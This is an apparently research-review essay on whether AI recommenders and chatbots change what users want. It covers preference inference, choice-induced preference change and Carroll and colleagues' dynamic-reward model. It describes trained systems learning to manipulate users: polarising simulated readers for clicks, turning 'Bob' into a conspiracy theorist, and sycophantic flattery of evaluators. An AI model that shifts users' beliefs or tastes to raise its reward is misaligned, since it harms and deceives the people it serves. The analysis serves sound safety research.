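This exposes a gap in the worked example. If the recommender group overestimates how much it likes woodworking, its share stays at 50% while the samplers' share stays at 20%. The table classifies that result as changed taste, but the group has actually formed a mistaken belief about its taste. To detect this, the recommender group should do the same sampling, one genre and one feature at a time, before the full menu appears. If its share then falls towards the samplers' share, the recommender had given people a false belief about their own tastes.

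Psychologists have taken shifting and inconsistent evaluations as a sign that people construct preferences on the spot. Della Lena and colleagues' model produces the same pattern from a consumer who learns rationally and whose tastes never change, which makes the evidence for changed tastes harder to interpret. Because the model assumes fixed tastes, it can't show that tastes never change, and they don't test it on people.

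### What behaviour cannot settle

Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, describes tastes as intractable but indispensable to economics, because tastes and expectations together determine what people choose. An observer who sees one choice therefore has at least two unknowns, the person's tastes and their expectations, and a third because people also make mistakes.

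Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors of the 2022 call, had worked on that third unknown with Sören Mindermann in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person with two components. One is a reward function R, which represents what she wants. The other is a planner p, which represents how she gets from wants to actions, with whatever mistakes she makes on the way. Her behaviour π is the result of both:

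π = p(R)

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function R can produce exactly that behaviour when paired with some planner p, the process that turns rewards into actions. Suppose a woman always clicks on woodworking and never on football. Three explanations fit every click: she wants woodworking and is good at getting what she wants, she wants football and reliably does the opposite of what would get it, or she wants nothing and clicks by reflex.

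The proof holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, so more data would not help. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. A person who pursues woodworking and a person who wants to avoid it but always acts against her wants take almost equally long to describe, because the second description only reverses the first in two places. The person who clicks by reflex takes about as long to describe as either.

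A reader might reasonably object that nobody would want football and never click on it. People often work out what others want by assuming that they mostly try to get it and that regret is a sign of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such assumptions have to come from outside the record of behaviour.

In the phone experiment, Allcott and colleagues assume that a person wants to keep to the limit she sets in advance, and that the extra half hour she would otherwise have spent is a lapse. That is plausible, particularly as people would give up money for the limits, but someone could argue that she wants to scroll in the evening and sets the limit only because she thinks she ought to want less. The same problem affects claims about preference change. If a feed doubles someone's viewing, it may have changed what she wants, or it may only have made her worse at acting on what she already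 wanted.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked what an AI system could find out about a biased user by watching or testing her. In their model, the user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of turning out well. She updates her beliefs after each result and tends to choose the option that looks best, but sometimes explores others. The observer sees her choices but not the results.

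The simplest bias in the paper is a fixed tendency to misread results. If a user overlooks a quarter of her good results, two options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time seem to her to succeed 60% and 30% of the time. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, and whose options actually succeed 60% and 30% of the time, is exactly as likely to make any given sequence of choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method using choices alone can distinguish the two users better than chance. In their simulations, machine-learning classifiers were right 50% of the time, however long the record.

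They also study confirmation bias, in which a user who is already confident in an option tends to register its failures as successes. Such a user can keep choosing a worse option indefinitely. After 1,000 rounds in one simulation, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased user by not choosing the best option.

An observer can better distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one by making an option fail several times in a row. The unbiased user gives up on the option, while the biased user explains the failures away and sticks with it. In the simulations, 16 rounds of forced failures were enough to separate the two types well. A gentler version, which interfered only when the user picked the option herself, took 27 rounds.

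The intervention doesn't work for every bias. A user who only overlooks good results notices every failure, so she gives up just as an unbiased user would. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias, and which interventions would reveal a user who sometimes mistakes bad results for good ones.

They tested the method on simulated users, and they say that real users would not tolerate 16 failures in a row and that systems should never fabricate results. The method is also difficult to use for studying changed tastes. A viewer might sit through 16 dull woodworking videos because she discounts the dull ones, out of habit, or because she has come to love woodworking. The intervention separates the two kinds of user in the model, so a researcher needs good reasons for leaving out the others. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.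 Researchers can use the additional behaviour from an experiment to decide between a few candidate explanations, but not to justify their choice of candidates.

### What asking people can and cannot repair

Surveys can supply some of the information missing from behaviour. In the phone experiment, people's predictions showed that they knew about their habits. Nobody could have worked this out from their behaviour, because they hardly acted on that knowledge.

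In the viewing example, the researcher could ask people in January and June how much they expect to enjoy a particular woodworking clip, then show it and ask how much they enjoyed it. If expectations rise but ratings of the clip stay the same, people have probably learned what they like. If the ratings rise, their tastes have more likely changed, though they may also have learned how to follow the clip, a skill Stigler and Becker would call capital.

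Survey answers are sensitive to wording, and they also change too little when the substance of the question changes. *AI-megeddon*, a short University of Stirling blog post, reports that research has found both faults in the surveys economists have used since the 1980s to value things such as wildlife lost in an oil spill.

Random assignment can remove some survey bias. If a leading question raises everyone's rating by half a star, the half star cancels out when the researcher compares the groups. But if one group has spent six months woodworking and this has changed what its members mean by "interesting" or "four stars", that change doesn't cancel out. And if answers reflect people's tastes too weakly, a survey may miss a real change or understate it.

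Rewording a question doesn't help if the person doesn't know what she likes. The viewer who thinks she enjoys the joinery, when she actually enjoys the presenter's charm, will answer any question about joinery sincerely but wrongly. Answers are also behaviour, so inferring what she wants from what she says requires an assumption about how honest and self-aware she is, just as inferring it from her clicks does.

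The researcher also needs to ask the woodworking viewers in January what they want. Otherwise, the researcher will have to rely in June on what they remember wanting, and people who now love woodworking may well remember having always liked it.

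## What does psychology know about how preferences change?

Psychologists have fairly good evidence that choosing something makes people rate it slightly higher. They have much weaker evidence that this effect lasts, and they disagree about whether choosing changes what people want or what they believe about themselves. In the 2022 diagram, this effect is the arrow from behaviour to preference.

### The free-choice experiment

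The classic experiment dates from 1956. Brehm, in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, told 225 women at the University of Minnesota that they were helping manufacturers with consumer research. Each woman rated eight products worth about $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment she could choose between two of them. The experimenter boxed the one she chose, tied it with string and put it with her belongings. She then rated all eight again. (Nobody got to keep her product, which only two or three of the women seemed to resent.)

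Some women chose between two products that they had rated within about a point and a half of each other. Among those who read nothing new about the products, the average rating of the chosen product rose by 0.26 and that of the rejected one fell by 0.66, after correcting for the drift expected in any repeated rating. When the initial ratings were two or three points apart, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.38 and the rejected one's fell by 0.24. Ownership alone could not explain these changes, because women in another group received a product without choosing it and their ratings of it did not change on average.

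Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to Festinger, a woman who chooses the toaster over the lamp is uncomfortable about the lamp's good features and the toaster's bad ones, and she relieves the discomfort by revising her opinion of both. Daryl Bem later proposed self-perception theory, which explains the change without discomfort. In his account, people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, much as they would work out a stranger's, so the woman concludes from her choice that she must like the toaster. Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that dissonance has been the common explanation, but some researchers now think preferences change during the decision, as people look more closely at features they had skimmed over.

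Only the dissonance explanation clearly implies that the woman has a new preference in the strict sense. If Bem is right, she has a new belief about her taste, which may not have changed, and if she just looked more closely at the toaster, she learned more about it.

### An effect without any change

Psychologists had replicated Brehm's result for half a century when Chen and Risen argued, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), that his design would produce it even if nobody's preferences changed.

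To see why, suppose a woman's true liking for a lamp is 5.4 and for a radio 4.6. Her ratings vary a little around these values, as everyone's do, and the first time she rates them both come out at 5. Offered a choice between them, she takes the lamp because she likes it more. If she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 5.4 for the lamp and 4.6 for the radio. The experimenter sees the lamp rise by 0.4 and the radio fall by the same amount, and reports that choosing has opened a gap of 0.8, even though her liking for both has not changed.

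This happens even when people choose imperfectly. If 80% of people with these tastes take the lamp and 20% take the radio, the average gap in favour of the chosen item is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.48. The gap falls to zero only if they choose at random.

Chen and Risen apply the same reasoning to an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) with four-year-olds. Each child was given three stickers she seemed to like equally. She chose between A and B, and then between the rejected one and C. Children who had rejected B chose it over C only 37% of the time, which the experimenters compared with 50%. But there are six possible orders of preference among three stickers, and rejecting B rules out the three with B above A. C is above B in two of the remaining three. So B should be chosen about a third of the time even if no child changed her mind, and 37% is no evidence that rejecting a sticker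 made anyone like it less.

Brehm had left out 48 women who chose the product they had rated lower. He checked their ratings and found that these, too, had moved in favour of what they chose, if anything. But this shift could occur without any change in preference, because people whose choice contradicts their first rating are the most likely to have given an inaccurate first rating, which a second rating will tend to correct.

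Chen and Risen supported the argument with a mathematical proof, but *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) shows that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although a restricted version holds. Chen and Risen's experiments are harder to dismiss. In the first, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and also chose between the two they had initially ranked seventh and ninth. Half made that choice between the rankings, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. The other half chose only after both rankings, but their prints had already moved apart by 1.75 places before they chose. The difference between the groups was well within chance.

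In the second experiment, with 100 students, the choice mattered more because participants expected to take home the print they picked. This time the figures were 1.94 places for those who chose before re-ranking and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards (p = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). So choosing may have added about one place to the roughly one place that appeared without it.

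### What is left after the repair

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose tastes never changed and found that the artefact was bigger for hard choices than for easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts that pattern, which psychologists had taken as evidence for it. Izuma and Murayama also pooled four experiments that corrected for the artefact. The average effect was d = 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42, compared with 0.61 in an earlier pooling of uncorrected studies. (The statistic d expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.)

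*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies covering 2,191 people and found an effect of d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. It found no evidence that selective publication explained the effect. The studies were small, at about 50 people each, but together they are the best reason to think that behaviour changes preferences, though the effect is only about two-thirds as large as earlier estimates.

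It is less clear what it is about choosing that changes preferences, and one of the corrected designs shows why. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be there. They then told participants that two destination names would flash up too briefly to read, and asked them to pick the one they preferred. In fact, the screen showed only a nonsense string such as "%^!x". Participants saw the two destinations afterwards, with a star over the one they had supposedly picked. Since taste could not have guided the choice, the artefact could not arise. Ratings of the "chosen" places still rose, while ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and ratings did not change.

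Participants believed that their hidden preferences had guided their choices. Someone who believes that, and then sees a star marking Thailand as her choice, has a reason to think she would enjoy Thailand more than she had supposed. Sharot and colleagues acknowledge that self-perception theory explains their result as well as dissonance does. If self-perception theory is right, the experiment gave participants false beliefs about their own tastes, like that of the viewer who overrated the joinery.

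Some studies do not find the effect. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* found no change in 44 people's ratings of chosen or rejected landscape pictures after blind choices between them. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment with money at stake. The experimenters randomly made one option objectively better, so that participants picked it for the money and the choice revealed nothing about their tastes. In later choices between risky options, participants showed no sign of having come to favour what they had picked before.

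These results may be compatible. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from the literature that choosing changes preferences most often when they were already weak or uncertain. The preferences of a person who has hardly thought about Thailand can change more than those of a person comparing sums of money. Another possible explanation is that ratings of imaginary holidays are easier to change than real choices.

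The artefact does not affect other experiments on behaviour and liking in which everyone does the same thing, because the researcher never sorts people by what they chose. Students who went through a severe initiation to join a group liked the group more than students who had a mild one. Students who agreed to write an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position more than students who had no choice about writing it. The essay method, called induced compliance, was among the most popular ways of producing dissonance until Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, tried to reproduce the effect across many laboratories and failed. Sleegers (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, says the team never set out to refute dissonance theory and tested only one of its methods. That is fair, but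 much of the theory's reputation rested on that method.

### How long does it last?

If a choice raises a rating for only an hour, the change hardly matters for anyone's life. The evidence on how long such changes last is thin and contradictory. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a paper on preferences for smells, reviews two early experiments. In one, the shift in ratings of books held steady for the 30 minutes the experimenters measured. In the other, people who had chosen between jobs showed no change at first, regret after four minutes, the expected shift after fifteen, and no change after ninety.

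Sharot's group asked people to rate destinations again two and a half to three years after choosing between them. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* reports that the change in preference persisted, but only for choices that participants had made themselves. The sample was 39 undergraduates, according to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*. Izuma and Murayama doubt the finding for two reasons. The control choices, which were meant to measure the artefact, were made three years after the others and may have been either more erratic or less erratic than those. Sharot's paper also did not report a significant difference in the comparison that matters, between the real and control choices at the three-year mark.

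A third answer is that people's preferences may change simply because they believe they chose something. In choice blindness experiments, a person sees photos of two faces and picks the more attractive one. The experimenter then secretly hands her the other photo and asks why she chose it. Many people don't notice the switch. Johansson (2013) found that these mistaken choices could influence later preferences, but *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, an experiment in Singapore, found no effect on ratings two weeks later.

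### Being shown things and being told things

People can also come to like things just by seeing them repeatedly. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed students made-up words, characters resembling Chinese and photographs of men's faces, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. The more often students had seen an item, the more favourably they judged it. This effect falls under the arrow from choice architecture to preference in the 2022 diagram.

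Students said how much they thought they would like the men, but for the words and characters they guessed whether the meaning was good or bad, which is a belief rather than a preference. The broader finding has still held up well. Robert Bornstein pooled over 200 experiments in 1989 and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking. He also found that the effect weakens after very many repetitions.

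This link is probably the better supported of the two, but most of the studies use things that participants had never seen before and had no reason to care about, such as made-up words. The results may not apply to preferences like wanting to spend one's evenings on woodworking.

Framing can change what people choose without changing their preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are identical. A patient who would switch back as soon as the doctor rephrased the sentence has not acquired a new preference, so framing supports an arrow from choice architecture to behaviour. The same goes for much of the evidence about a person's physical and mental state, which is the closest Kanwal and Tran come to the diagram's arrow from capability. Hunger,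 for example, makes people more impatient, but only until they eat. The diagram also proposes that learning a skill gives people new tastes, but these experiments don't test that.

Persuasion works through what people are told. The most influential account of it, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, holds that people process messages in two ways. By "elaboration" they mean careful thought. In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, they had students listen to a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Some students thought it would apply to them, and others thought it would start in ten years. Those who expected to take the exam were swayed mainly by the strength of the arguments. The others were influenced more by whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a class of schoolchildren.

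According to the model, attitudes that people reach by careful thought last longer and guide behaviour better than attitudes they pick up from cues such as the speaker's expertise. If so, the more lasting changes in attitude come mostly through changes in belief.

Experiments have changed people's values, which ought to be the hardest thing to change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites a review of 25 experiments that tried to change how people rank values such as achievement or helping others. The effects were small to medium. After one 30-minute exercise, researchers could still detect the change four weeks later. Most of the choice experiments didn't check for effects that long afterwards.

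Experimenters in those studies asked people to analyse their reasons for holding a named value, primed them with particular values, or made them dissatisfied with themselves. A participant who has just spent half an hour on why helping others matters can probably guess which answer the experimenter wants, though the pressure to give it should weaken over four weeks. Rahman and colleagues also distinguish a person's lasting hierarchy of values, which changes over years, from the priorities active when she makes a judgement. Recent experience brings some values to mind, but this effect fades. A questionnaire given straight after an exercise can't show which of the two has changed.

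### Which of these could a system repeat?

For a system that deals with someone every day, the size of one push matters less than how much of it survives until the next. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each day's use raises a person's liking for something by 0.1 points, and that a fraction f of the accumulated rise carries over to the following day. The total then approaches

0.1 / (1 − f)

If a daily push shifts a preference by 0.1 points and half of the accumulated shift carries over to the next day, the total levels off at 0.2 points, which nobody would notice. If 90% carries over, it reaches a full point, and if nothing fades, it passes three points in about a month. Experiments on choice have mostly measured the effect of a single push. Their estimates of how long that effect lasts range from under ninety minutes to three years, so we can't tell from them which case is realistic.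 The calculation also assumes that the tenth push works as well as the first.

Mere exposure seems the easiest to repeat because the person only has to keep looking. A system that detects a drop in her clicks can stop showing an item for a while before she tires of it.

It is harder to change people's preferences through the choices they make. In the experiments by Sharot and colleagues, people's ratings did not change when a computer chose for them, which suggests that a video that plays automatically would change preferences less than one picked from two thumbnails. The effect should also weaken with repetition, because once a person has come to like one of two similar things more, the choice between them is no longer close. But a system with millions of items can keep finding close pairs, perhaps by matching the last winner against something new, and it can concentrate on subjects where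 the person has no firm opinion yet. No one in these studies made the same kind of choice daily for six months, so we don't know whether the small shifts would add up.

Arguments can also be repeated, provided they vary, and a conversational system can tailor them to the person. The half-hour exercises on values need a participant who is willing to write. A video feed seems unlikely to get anyone to do one, but a chatbot that asks people to talk through their reasons already does something similar.

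## Why might a trained AI system change what its users want, and can its objective prevent this?

A system trained to maximize reward will tend to change its users' tastes if doing so brings in more reward, even if no one intends it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight alternative objectives and found that each fails in some simple case, either because it still rewards influence that people would object to or because it rewards doing almost nothing. Their evidence consists of small mathematical examples, and related work uses simulated users, so the evidence is better for judging what objectives reward than what deployed systems do.

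### From clicks to tastes

Stuart Russell's warning that software rewarded for clicks would learn to modify the user was informal. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, made it precise with a causal diagram. They imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One of them cares about politics, and the other saw his friends in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for the two, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable, θ, for the interests that clicks don't reveal. A recommendation can then earn reward by two routes:

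recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → θ → later click → reward

Designers want the system to use the direct route. Kasirzadeh and Evans call using the route through θ user tampering. By their definition, tampering is learnable if the system could raise its expected reward by changing θ. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on the user's interests. Researchers can apply this test directly in a simulation by switching off that effect and retraining the system, but no company can do so with its real users.

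Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so a change in θ could be a change in what someone wants or in what they believe.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to test whether a standard algorithm would find the route through θ. The recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five simulated users has a probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for articles from the other two sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises a left-wing or right-wing user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 0.75. They based this very simplified rule on studies which found that seeing a lot of opposing content can polarise social media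 users. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the kind of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then showed left-wing articles for the rest of the session and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise the centrist user, on whom opposing articles had no effect. The same three phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not in its training.

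Rough arithmetic shows why this increases clicks. If the recommender shows the strong left user only left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks from 30 articles. Suppose instead that eight right-wing articles (an invented number) were enough to bring her to the limit of 0.75. Those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, so their result shows that an ordinary algorithm will find and use such an effect if it exists, but not that real users respond this way. They also tested a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate so far. It earned about as much reward. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the polarising policy even though a policy without that strategy did about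 as well. But the comparison is imperfect, because about a third of the random articles come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarises users by accident.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most existing remedies for a related problem, reward-function tampering, in which a system alters the rule that scores it, don't carry over to recommenders that change their users. A recommender's scoring rule, such as one point per click, stays the same while the user changes. Three of the remedies also assume that the hidden variable doesn't affect what the system observes next. In recommendation it must affect this, because a system that can't observe how users respond can't learn what to recommend.

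A fourth remedy is more promising. The designer first builds a model of the user's preferences, then rewards the system for the clicks this model predicts rather than for actual clicks, so the system gets no extra reward for changing those preferences. But the model goes out of date. Someone who becomes interested in politics on her own would still see little political content, because the old model predicts that she won't click on it.

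### A model in which the reward can change

The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) that Carroll and colleagues proposed makes it possible to compare such remedies. It has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩

- S is the set of situations that can arise, such as what is on the screen.
- Θ is the set of states that the person can be in. Each state θ determines how she evaluates things.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
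- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the situation becomes s′ and the person becomes θ′, if the system takes action a in situation s while she is in state θ.
- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person would give, when in state θ, to a step that starts in s, includes action a and ends in s′.

A step therefore has one score for each state in Θ, and these scores can disagree. The designer has to decide which state's score to use for each step, even if she treats θ as one more feature of the situation.

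Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state because it covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including her beliefs and moods. A change in θ is therefore not always a preference change in the strict sense. They agree that a full stomach or a new belief should generally not count as a preference change, but the methods that learn reward functions from people's behaviour can't reliably separate these influences from wants, and the DR-MDP uses the mixed reward functions that those methods produce.

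The model also needs a baseline, for which Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. They call the course θ would take under this policy its natural evolution. A system influences the person if it makes θ follow a different course from its natural evolution, or the same courses with different probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

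This definition also covers side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happens to change people. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the objective would create an influence incentive, even though the system gets no reward for changing people. Kasirzadeh and Evans would not call this tampering, because their definition requires the change to increase the system's reward.

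### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in his natural state, in which he dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist at the next step and stays one as long as the system keeps showing them. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

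Bob scores each conspiracy theory at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues describe a second example, about an AI personal trainer, as mathematically identical. In that example, doing nothing is worth +10 to the original self and −100 to the altered self, so the same values should hold for Bob.

A recommender trained on engagement receives its reward from Bob as he is at each moment. Over H steps, if it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, it collects

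−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

and if it does nothing, it collects 10H. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and inaction earns 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and inaction 30, so from then on it pays to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. (If inaction were worth nothing, the two would tie at two steps, and influence would still win from the third.)

The original Bob would instead give this policy −100 for each of the H steps, including those after he has changed, for a total of −100H. Over ten steps, the scores are as follows.

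| Policy over ten steps | Bob as he is at each step | Original Bob | Altered Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracy theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, and the altered Bob wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by the preferences the person would have in every possible state. The engagement objective resolves the ambiguity, though nobody decided that it should, by counting the original Bob's objection once, at the first step, and the altered Bob's approval at each of the other nine.

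A defender of the engagement objective could argue that −100 is the wrong score, because if Bob really objected to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first step low enough to outweigh everything that follows. That score would have to be below −800 over ten steps and below −8,900 over a hundred. But if the original Bob can adjust his scores to get the result he wants, so can the altered Bob, and neither has any reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. The engagement objective also adds points from two different states of mind as though a point meant the same in both, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether it does.

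### Short and long horizons

A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it tries to maximise reward. Some researchers have recommended short horizons to prevent influence, while others have pointed to kinds of influence that a longer horizon removes. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects.

A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a user takes 50 steps to form a habit, a system that plans over 20 steps can't learn during training that forming the habit increases its reward.

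It also gives influence more time to make up for its initial loss. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory earns 110 less than doing nothing would have, and each later one earns 90 more, so the system recovers the loss at the third step.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies to cases with a finite number of situations, two possible states of the person and no randomness, in which the person can never change back. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the very long run, with the person as she is at each moment supplying the reward. The theorem states that if some policy π satisfies

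r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

then the engagement objective creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. Here θ₀ is the original state and θ′ the altered one, s₀ is the starting situation and s′ is the situation just after the change. The maximum is over every policy π₀ that never changes the person, and ε is a positive number.

Under the theorem, a patient system will alter a person if the altered person can give even slightly more reward per step than the original ever could. Any reward lost in making the change doesn't matter in the end, because the loss happens once and the gain continues forever. A change that loses 1,000 points and then gains 0.1 points per step makes up the loss after 10,000 steps. The theorem doesn't distinguish between good and bad changes, so it applies equally to a tutor that gets a child to love reading.

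The remaining effect works the other way, because a system with a longer horizon can account for later losses that it would otherwise miss. Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user who trusts her feed gives 3 points for clickbait and 2 for news. One piece of clickbait disillusions her, and from then on she gives 0 for clickbait and 1 for news. A system with a horizon of one step always shows her clickbait first. Over a horizon of ten steps, showing clickbait first and then news earns 12 points, while showing only news earns 20.

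The best ten-step plan earns 21 by showing news nine times and then clickbait at the last step, when it can't make any later steps worse. But a system that makes a new plan before each step, always looking at least two steps ahead, keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it.

Carroll and colleagues say YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But they warn that a horizon long enough to remove clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn to form addictive habits in users. They say it is still an open empirical question whether real recommenders discover such harmful long-term strategies.

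There is no general rule for choosing a safe horizon. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influence greatly reduces reward at first, then brings high reward, then brings less and less. It is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tried horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem with either and might wrongly conclude that every horizon in between was safe. In another, very artificial example, influence is the best policy exactly when the horizon is odd.

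### Eight ways to choose a judge

If changing the horizon can't solve the problem, perhaps a better choice of whose scores to add up can. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in this choice. They apply them to Bob, the clickbait case and Derek, a man adapted from the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it.

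| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | Clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end, for every step | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start, for every step | Does nothing | Encourages him | Clickbait |
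| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the AI | Does nothing | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at each step, but the AI must leave her natural evolution unchanged | Does nothing | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for the next step only | Does nothing | Encourages him | Clickbait |
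| Privileged reward | One state that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Does nothing | Leaves him alone | News |

(Bob starts in his natural state, and the clickbait results are for horizons of one or two steps.)

Real-time reward is the engagement objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Final reward assumes that people judge best in hindsight. It gives the system even more freedom to influence them, because it ignores the original Bob's objection entirely. Even if the system plans only one step ahead, it scores higher by changing Bob, because the changed Bob evaluates the result.

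An AI system can still gain from changing a person when its objective is initial reward, which counts only the original person's scores. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Derek, who at first values being a poet above everything else. The system pushes him into poetry, which makes him hate it. It keeps him there because his original self would have approved, even though he now scores each step at −10.

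Initial reward can also produce what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, which keeps people as they were when the system learned their preferences. They describe a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user named Charlie. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the chatbot later may not help, because Charlie may still approve of those patterns as a result of its encouragement. The remedy Kasirzadeh and Evans considered, freezing a model of the user's preferences at the start, has the same weakness.

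Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by judging each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the AI. This doesn't help Derek, because he would have gone on dreaming about poetry without the AI, so every step is still judged by the preferences of a man who dreams about poetry. Using this objective also means giving up on helping people become better than they would have become by themselves.

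A system trained with myopic reward is rewarded only for the next step, so it has no incentive to change users for the sake of later reward. But it still favors clickbait, which is rewarded immediately, and ignoring later steps also makes it less useful. Kasirzadeh and Evans nevertheless suggest something close to myopic reward for part of a recommender. The part that represents the user would not use reinforcement learning, while the parts that represent other interests, such as those of content creators, could.

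With privileged reward, the designer chooses which version of the person the system should be judged by, such as the person with full information and no biases. The results will be good if the designer chooses well, but the objective doesn't specify how to choose. Even a well-chosen version can want something that would change the person into someone else, as the ambitious Derek does.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives in the table that avoid influence in all three cases. Both do so by doing nothing each time. Carroll and colleagues count showing the news as doing nothing because they assume the feed would have shown it by default.

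### Training on feedback

Developers mostly train chatbots on people's judgements of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to final reward, because the evaluator judges an answer after it has already affected her. An answer can score well because it is good, but also because it flatters her, sounds authoritative or leaves out whatever would have made her doubt it. Carroll and colleagues interpret sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as an effect of this kind.

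Even a small effect is enough to steer training. Suppose two answers are equally helpful but one flatters the evaluator, and 60% of evaluators (an invented figure) prefer it. Under the usual formula, σ(r₁ − r₂) = 0.6, so the flattering answer's reward is about 0.4 points higher. The chatbot can earn this extra reward in every conversation where flattery fits.

The comparison with final reward is loose, and Carroll and colleagues also list the same training method under myopic reward. If the developer scores each answer separately, training doesn't reward the chatbot for changing what a user wants in ways that would raise its scores only several answers later. Training a chatbot over whole conversations against a fixed reward model would be closer to initial reward, which risks lock-in. So the kind of influence a chatbot is likely to have depends on training details that developers usually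 choose for other reasons.

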